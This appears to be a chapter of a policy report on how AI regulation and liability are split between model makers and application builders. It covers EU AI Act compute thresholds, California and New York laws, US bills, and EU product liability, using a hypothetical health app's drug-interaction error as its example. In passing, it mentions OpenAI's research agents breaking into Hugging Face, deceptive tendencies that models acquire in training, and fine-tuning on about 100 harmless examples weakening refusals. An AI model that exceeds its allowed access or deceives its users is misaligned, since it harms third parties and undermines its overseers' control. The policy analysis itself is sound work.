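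Regulators would start with voluntary guidance for both model makers and application builders. Any regulation of model makers would require them to consider how others might modify their models. A model maker could test modified versions before release and leave a safety margin for changes it can't predict. It could also monitor its fine-tuning service and run extra checks on any customer whose fine-tuning uses more than a tenth of the computing used to train the original model.

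This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small, but many of the duties would be impractical for open-weight models. A model maker might also forbid harmless modifications to protect itself, or set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules prohibit. Lawmakers could close the subsidiary loophole by holding the company with economic control responsible.

Williams and colleagues would introduce direct duties for builders only if these measures left too much risk. They suggest three questions to decide who should have them:

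1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Did the builder knowingly weaken the model's safeguards in a significant way?
3. Does the builder have another reason to think the risk might be unacceptable, such as a warning from the model maker?

A builder that answered yes to the first question and to either of the others would have to register and show either that the modified model's risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective steps to reduce it.

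The word "knowingly" would reward builders for not checking whether their changes had weakened a model's refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning can do this by accident, as it did with the clinical assistant in *SafeTune*. A builder that hadn't checked could honestly answer no to the second question, and perhaps to the third. Requiring commercial builders to run a short standard test after modifying a regulated model would remove that reward, and it would cost much less than a full safety case.

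Reed and colleagues would divide the duties because no single company has full knowledge and full control. The regulated business that uses the AI, such as a bank, would keep the main responsibility, but its suppliers would have duties based on what they know and how far they can prevent harm.

### Rules for large companies

Some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that this approach is appealing because training compute is fairly easy to measure, it correlates strongly with what a given type of model can do, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

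Caputo (2025) warns that this reasoning depends on progress continuing to come from ever-larger initial training runs, which regulators can track through the resources they use. If progress comes from later training, or from giving a model more time to work on each question, training compute becomes a less reliable guide to risk.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies. Their sample wording covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plan to spend that much this year. They compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the institution because its products and risks change quickly.

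Their criticism of rules for models goes beyond measurement. A company might let a competitor steal a powerful training method, fail to detect a saboteur on its staff, or use several individually harmless models together in a dangerous way. A rule applied to each model separately could miss all of these. A rule triggered by the discovery of a dangerous ability would also give companies a reason not to look for one.

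Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules for particular uses can be even more burdensome. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions such as hiring. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Users can also do little to detect a deceptive tendency that a model acquired in training.

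Company-based rules suit unreleased research models, which have no users. Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It would also avoid arguments over whether an update counts as a new model, since a covered company could report on all its models at regular intervals.

A company might try to avoid the $1 billion trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that so few companies spend this much that evasion would be obvious.

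They admit that, beyond making important infrastructure more resistant to attack, they "do not have any very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to companies that spend much less. Open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, so this weakness could matter soon. Harvey's roughly $860,000 of computing for Tenet would be less than a thousandth of the threshold under their test.

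### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act regulates models and uses separately. The European Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, set out the duties of general-purpose model makers. Since 2 August 2025, these makers have had to document their models, give application builders the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

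The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The makers of such models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to test models, order their recall and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

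A builder's duties depend mainly on how people will use the product. The Act's strictest duties for AI products apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. These duties, which include managing risks, keeping logs and allowing human oversight, were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amending law came into force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

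For 16 months, the EU can enforce its rules for model makers but not its main rules for high-risk products. This resembles the case where Laufer and colleagues set a minimum for the model maker alone, and safety rose slightly in all three fields.

Builders of many products will have few duties even after 2027. Harvey's service for law firms probably falls outside the high-risk list, which covers AI that helps courts interpret the law but not AI that helps lawyers advise clients. A companion chatbot probably falls outside the list too, although its builder must make sure users know they are talking to an AI.

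A model maker's own products can also have a different supervisor from its customers' products. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the products their makers build on them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement role. If Anthropic and an independent builder sold similar recruitment tools built on Claude, the AI Office could supervise Anthropic's tool while a national authority supervised the builder's.

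The guidelines exempt some free and open-source models from the documentation duties, but only if they pose no systemic risk and anyone can use them without a separate commercial licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some larger companies to sign a separate agreement, so the model probably doesn't qualify for the exemption.

A foreign model maker can also state clearly that others may not use its model in the EU. If a builder then puts the model into a product and sells it there, the builder becomes responsible as the model's provider. A model maker could therefore pass its duties to builders by adding a sentence to its licence.

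### Does a third of the computing make a new model?

The guidelines' one-third test determines when a builder that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the test applies only to outside companies and that a builder's duties as provider are limited to its modification. If the original maker trains its model further, the result counts as the same model, however much computing the training uses.

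Tenet is a useful test case. Suppose that each of Harvey's 150 or so processors performed 400 trillion useful operations a second for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds:

150 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

Harvey would compare this with a third of the computing used to train Kimi K3. If it could not find or estimate that figure, under the guidelines it would instead use a third of a legal threshold, which for a model with systemic risk comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is nearly eleven times what Harvey used. Even if its processors were five times as fast, Harvey would reach only about half the limit. Moonshot would remain the provider of the model, and Harvey would have only the duties that come with its product.

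The substitute limit produces an odd result for weaker models. If the original model posed no systemic risk and nobody could estimate its training compute, the limit would be a third of 10²³ operations, and Harvey's run would be about nine times that. A builder could therefore take on duties for modifying an obscure, weak model that it would avoid if it used the same amount of compute to modify one of the most capable models.

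Cursor's Composer 2.5, by contrast, probably exceeds the one-third limit. Cursor says its own training accounted for 85% of the total computing. That is 5.7 times as much as went into the original open-weight model, or about 17 times the limit.

The result could still depend on how Cursor counts its computing. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computing that directly contributes to changing the weights, but for one with systemic risk they also count work such as generating training data. Cursor trains its models on repeated attempts at programming tasks, so much of its computing may go into those attempts.

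Whichever way the Commission counts it, compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve a finished model. Most of these raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Weakening a model's refusals can take even less work, and training on as few as 100 harmless examples has done it. The Commission says that few modifications meet its test today and that it may change its approach.

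### American laws, promises and proposals

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

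New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing and revenue, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

By the calculation above, Harvey's own training of Tenet came to about 0.3% of SB 53's threshold. But the law counts a model's original training together with any later modifications, and its wording doesn't make clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has itself "trained" one. Harvey would avoid the extra duties for large developers for now, because its last reported recurring revenue was only a little over $400 million.

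Cursor's planned model is a much clearer case. At the same speed per processor, the 100,000 processors Cursor is using would pass 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, is also well above the revenue threshold.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, warns that legal definitions of advanced models may diverge. SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment of its definitions, while the European Commission can change its thresholds as technology improves. The think tank wants Congress to have a federal centre define these models by their dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulators can define those abilities well enough to use them as a trigger for regulation.

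SB 53 also lets each company decide what goes into its safety plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger rules, wrote in July 2026 that no American law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

Newer proposals would give the federal government more power, but not all of them would answer that complaint. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act wouldn't set binding federal safety standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators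 inside AI companies, though most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

These proposals would have different effects if builders made more of their own models. Approval before release would come too late for models people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K3, unless the law treated each modified version as a new release. Evaluators inside companies could examine unreleased research models, but only at the companies the law covered, and a government could hardly send evaluators to thousands of builders.

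The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Under an accord signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord covers Cursor's models only because SpaceX bought Cursor. It does not cover independent builders such as Harvey, or Moonshot, which made the model Harvey adapted.

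The executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Its rules would have the force of law for all developers of frontier AI, who could appeal its decisions to a government agency and then to federal court. Industry bodies can update technical rules quickly, but they may favour their largest members, which in this case would include companies that compete with the application builders they supply.

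### Builders between the thresholds

The table shows who would have the main duties for three kinds of model made by builders. It leaves out duties that depend on how people use the product.

| Rule | Builder fine-tunes a downloaded model, as with Tenet | Builder does most of the training, as with Composer 2.5 | Builder trains from scratch, as Cursor is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Original model maker | Probably the builder, for its changes | Builder |
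| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Original model maker, if large enough; the builder's position is unclear | Depends on total computing and revenue | Builder, if large enough |
| White House accord | Nobody | SpaceX, as Cursor's owner | SpaceX, as Cursor's owner |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test | Original model maker, if it spends enough | SpaceX, as Cursor's owner | SpaceX, as Cursor's owner |

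Regulators can easily identify builders that train a leading model from scratch, because training one takes so many processors and so much money. The largest gap in regulation involves builders that modify another company's model. A company like Harvey can sell a modified model to thousands of organisations while the main legal duties stay with the foreign company that made the original, which can't inspect or repair the modified version.

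A narrow rule could cover much of this gap. Any company that sold a modified version of a regulated model to many customers would have to repeat a standard set of safety tests and give the results to a regulator. The rule would be based on the number of customers because computing and research spending don't measure how many people a weakened model could affect. It would exempt most hobbyists, and a company with Harvey's revenue could afford the tests.

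The regulator would need to set the pass mark at least as high as careful builders already score, and keep the model makers' duties in place. Otherwise model makers could leave more of the work to builders, as in the backfiring game. Even a strict pass mark would do little about a builder that had few customers but gave its modified weights away, because anyone could then run the model without buying the product.

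## Who pays when an AI application causes harm?

Liability law determines who pays for harm that regulation fails to prevent. The threat of having to pay also gives companies a reason to be careful, including builders that no AI regulator supervises. When an independent builder's product injures someone, the builder is usually the easiest company to sue. Whether the model maker also has to pay depends on how the builder got the model, what caused the fault and the terms of their contract.

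### One patient and three companies

Suppose a small European company rents a model from a large model maker and builds a health app around it. A private clinic offers the app to its patients. One of them takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks the app whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The app says yes. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital with losses of €200,000.

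| Type of claim | Who faces it | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Builder, clinic, perhaps the model maker | The company owed her a duty of care, took too little care and so caused the injury |
| Product liability | Builder | The app was defective and caused the injury, however careful the builder was |
| Component liability | Model maker | The model was defective and made the app defective |
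| Contractual indemnity | Builder or model maker | The contract makes one company reimburse the other |

The patient can bring the first three claims. The companies use the fourth against each other, usually after one of them has paid her.

Negligence depends on what a company could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system's workings are transparent. That would make negligence a weak claim against most AI companies. This patient has a better case than most, because every pharmacist knows the danger of combining warfarin and ibuprofen, and the builder could have tested the app on common drug combinations.

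Under product liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the builder was careless. The European Parliament and Council's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. An app is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A notice telling users to consult a doctor doesn't make an otherwise defective app safe, and the builder stays liable if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A clinic that put its own name on the app would count as a manufacturer too.

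The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If she has a plausible case, the court can order the builder to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the builder refuses. It must also presume one if the app didn't meet safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury. If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The builder can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

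The builder's best argument may be that the app only gave the patient information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone-Verlag. Its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The patient can answer that the Directive lists AI systems as software, and that her complaint is about the app's design, such as the lack of a check for drug interactions. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish defective software from bad advice.

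### If the builder rents the model

A rented model is a component of the app. If a defect in the model makes the app defective, the builder and the model maker are both liable, and the patient can claim the full €200,000 from either.

The model maker is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the app's design or in instructions the builder gave it. Suppose the builder's software left out the patient's list of medicines to save tokens, so the model answered as if she took no other drugs. The builder's design is then to blame. If the model received the list and still said yes, this defence is much weaker. The outcome may therefore depend on a record of exactly what the app sent. If the model maker promised to keep no prompts, only the builder may have that record, so a builder that keeps no logs might be unable to prove that the model was at fault.

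Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. This defense doesn't apply when the defect comes from software they still control, including a faulty update or the lack of an update needed for safety. The maker of a rented model can change it at any time, so it remains responsible for the effects of those changes.

A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to argue here, because wrong medical answers are a familiar failure of AI models. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

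### If the builder downloads the model

A builder that downloads the model is still liable to the patient for the whole app, including parts that someone else made. But the patient may no longer have a second company to sue.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published the model as part of its research, the patient could probably claim only from the builder. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services has a much weaker claim to the exemption, since supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. Lawyers are still debating the limits, according to heise online's *Software providers beware*. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3, and the model's licence limits some commercial uses, so it probably isn't exempt.

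The original maker can also argue that fine-tuning made another company the manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then sells it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger.

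This test depends on risk rather than computing power, so a builder could be far below the AI Act's one-third computing threshold and still become liable as the manufacturer of the modified model. The clinical assistant in *SafeTune*, whose refusals weakened after medical training, might be an example. A builder can escape liability as a modifier by proving that the harm came from a part of the product it didn't affect. That would be hard after fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour on subjects outside the fine-tuning data.

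If the model's maker is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the company that imported the model or from the maker's authorised representative in the EU. This adds little if the builder imported the model itself.

The table shows who ends up paying in several versions of the example. It leaves out the clinic and legal costs. The builder has €50,000 and no insurance, and its contract for a rented model requires it to reimburse the model maker.

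| Situation | Patient receives | Builder pays | Model maker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented model, both companies liable | €200,000 | €50,000 | €150,000 |
| Rented model, only the builder's design at fault | €50,000 | €50,000 | Nothing |
| Model from a non-commercial project | €50,000 | €50,000 | Nothing |
| Model from a foreign company, which pays the judgment | €200,000 | Up to €50,000 | At least €150,000 |
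| Model from a foreign company, which ignores the judgment | €50,000 | €50,000 | Nothing |

In the first case, a richer builder would pay the whole €200,000, because the contract would make the builder cover the model maker's share. When the builder is poor, the contract protects the model maker very little, and the patient gets €150,000 more by having a second company to sue.

### Where the new rules apply

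EU countries must adopt the Directive by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that day. An app launched earlier stays under the old rules unless an update substantially modifies it, in which case it counts as a new product. Builders that change models every few months may therefore come under the new rules quickly.

Many countries will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Austria, the government's consultation ended on 12 November, but parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December.

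Private parties generally can't sue each other under a directive until national law adopts it. A patient in Austria might therefore have to use the older product liability law, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. National versions may also differ. Reed Smith notes that drafts in Finland and Sweden could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption for complex technology.

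### Losses the Directive doesn't cover

Under the Directive, people can claim compensation but companies cannot, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to private property or data. Financial loss alone doesn't count. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable without fault if the agent injured someone, but not if the agent only lost the customer's money.

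Most business uses of AI therefore fall outside these rules. If Harvey gave a law firm bad advice about a contract, or a coding agent deleted a bank's records, the customer would have to sue under its own contract with the supplier or for negligence. Hugging Face couldn't have used the Directive against OpenAI after the July break-in either, because Hugging Face is a company and the model responsible was never a product on the market.

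The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But the Act mainly lets authorities fine companies, and fines don't compensate victims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, which would cover at least some research models.

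### Google and the companion chatbot

The most important American ruling on a supplier's liability came from a case about a companion chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed language models at Google before leaving to start Character.AI, and Google later supplied the company with computing power, licensed its model and rehired the founders.

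In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of Garcia's claims proceed. Its order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) gives two ways a component's maker can be liable for a finished product. The component may itself be defective and cause the harm, or its maker may have taken a substantial part in building it into the product, in a way that made the product defective.

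The judge found that Garcia had alleged enough for her claim against Google to proceed. She claimed that Google had built the original model behind the app, contributed technology to its design and supplied computing that the app couldn't work without. Alleging only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough. The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped the app's maker, because Google's staff had researched the dangers of such models and Google had tailored its services to the company.

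The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the absence of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The patient in the health app example would face much the same distinction in Florida as in Europe.

At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling established no facts about Google's role. Google denied making any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). No jury therefore decided whether Google had supplied a defective component. The court documents didn't disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google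 and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how much of the settlement Google paid.

An ordinary model maker has a better defence than Google had, because it sells the same API to thousands of builders and may know nothing about a particular app. The judge contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a company in an earlier case, which had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but still hadn't taken a substantial part in building them into the cars. A patient suing the model maker over a medical app would probably have to show that the model itself was defective. If the model maker's engineers had helped to adapt the model for medicine, she could also argue that the company took a substantial part in building it into the app.

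OpenAI faces many more lawsuits, but they offer little guidance on how builders and model makers should share liability. OpenAI makes both the model and ChatGPT, so the courts don't have to decide which of the two was at fault. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued the company, following Florida in June, and that it also faced more than a dozen private suits. The states' allegations include dangerous medical advice and failures to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. The rulings could still affect builders by determining whether a chatbot is a product and what precautions its maker must take to protect teenagers.

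### What the contract shifts onto the builder

Standard API terms usually leave the builder with most of the risk. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, for example, required customers to cover third-party claims related to their applications. In return, OpenAI covered claims that its services infringed intellectual property. The terms also capped most of each side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

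Suppose the builder of the health app had paid €30,000 for tokens that year. Even if the builder proved that the model ignored the patient's medicines, such a cap might limit what it could recover from the model maker to €30,000. If the patient sued the model maker instead, the model maker could ask the builder to reimburse it.

None of this can reduce what a European patient receives, because the Directive forbids contracts from limiting a company's liability to the injured person. It restricts much less how companies divide the cost afterwards, and it expressly allows a small software supplier to agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer won't recover the compensation from the supplier. This provision was meant to protect small suppliers that sell to large manufacturers, but in AI the supplier is often the large company and the manufacturer a start-up. For large suppliers, the Directive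 leaves the question to national law, so courts in different countries may treat a harsh indemnity differently.

A large builder can probably negotiate better terms, such as a higher liability cap or a promise that the model maker will pay for defects in the model. The evidence is indirect because companies rarely publish negotiated contracts. Anthropic redesigned its record-keeping to suit large customers, which suggests that those customers could also bargain over liability. But the model maker might charge more per token for accepting the risk, which would pass some of the cost back to the builder. Reed Smith also advises companies to specify in their contracts who supplies safety updates and who must hand over the information needed to defend a claim.

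Builders that download a model under a standard permissive licence can't negotiate the terms, which typically offer the model "as is" and disclaim all liability. If most value moved to a few large builders renting closed models, those builders could make model makers accept more of the risk, whereas if it moved to thousands of small builders using free models, the builders would carry nearly all of it.

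### Who can prevent the harm, and who can pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. That party will then take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. But this works only if the party can pay for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company with few assets has too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it owns.

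Both ideas apply to the health app. Suppose it would injure ten of its 100,000 users each year, with each injury costing €200,000. Connecting the app to a database of drug interactions would cost €100,000 a year and prevent eight of the injuries. The builder can therefore prevent €1.6 million of harm a year for €100,000. But if it has only €50,000 to lose, it is better off skipping the database and risking bankruptcy.

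The model maker can pay, but it can't see that this patient takes warfarin unless the app sends that information. Suppose it could prevent five of the ten injuries by spending €3 million to train the model better on medicine. For one app, that would save only €1 million. If 50 similar apps used the same model, the training would prevent 250 injuries a year and save €50 million. The cheapest way to prevent harm therefore depends on how many products share the fault, and a model maker should pay for faults that recur across many of them.

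Liability could also lead a model maker to check who its customers are. It could require builders of medical applications to have insurance or pass a drug-interaction test, and it could do either without reading patients' conversations. But it might find it easier to read more of its customers' traffic or to refuse small medical builders altogether.

An open-weight developer abroad can take precautions cheaply before it releases a model, but it can't fix copies that have already been downloaded, and a European court may be unable to make it pay for harm. The builder is then the only company within the court's reach that can test the model. Under a standard indemnity, a solvent builder pays all the damages whether it rents a model or downloads one, so liability gives it little reason to prefer renting. When a builder that can't cover the damages switches to a free model, it passes much of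 the risk on to its patients.

### Joint liability, safe harbours and compulsory insurance

Joint liability lets the patient collect full compensation from either company. The EU's rules already impose it when both are liable. The companies know more than she does about what went wrong, so they are better placed to argue over how much each should pay. Joint liability also gives model makers a reason to avoid careless customers. The main objection is that the richer company may pay for someone else's mistake. A model maker that charged €30,000 a year could face a €150,000 bill after a minor fault in its model combined with a serious one in the app. The component maker's defence protects the model maker only if the app's design or the builder's instructions caused the defect.

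A safe harbour would protect a company from some or all claims if it had followed an approved standard. A small builder would know which tests to run, and the protection could persuade it to run them. The main objection is that the patient bears the loss whenever the standard misses something. Standards also go out of date quickly when models change every few weeks, and a protected company has no reason to do more than they require. The EU's rules leave little room for such protection, because national law can't limit what an injured person may claim under the Directive. Under a weaker version, for negligence claims only, courts would presume that a company had been careful if it met the standard, but the patient could prove otherwise.

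Compulsory insurance would deal most directly with builders that can't pay. In the example, an insurer would expect to pay €2 million a year in claims (€20 per user) for an app without the database and €400,000 (€4 per user) for one with it, before the insurer's own costs. The builder could save up to €1.6 million in premiums by spending €100,000 on the database, so even with only €50,000 in the bank, it would have a good reason to buy the database.

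The calculation works only if insurers can tell safe apps from unsafe ones. They have few past claims to go on, and some have sought to exclude AI from ordinary policies. If the law required cover that nobody would sell at a reasonable price, it would shut small builders out of the market. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring cover first for uses that can injure people, such as medicine, and by capping the amount each builder has to buy. For losses above the cap, the Directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.
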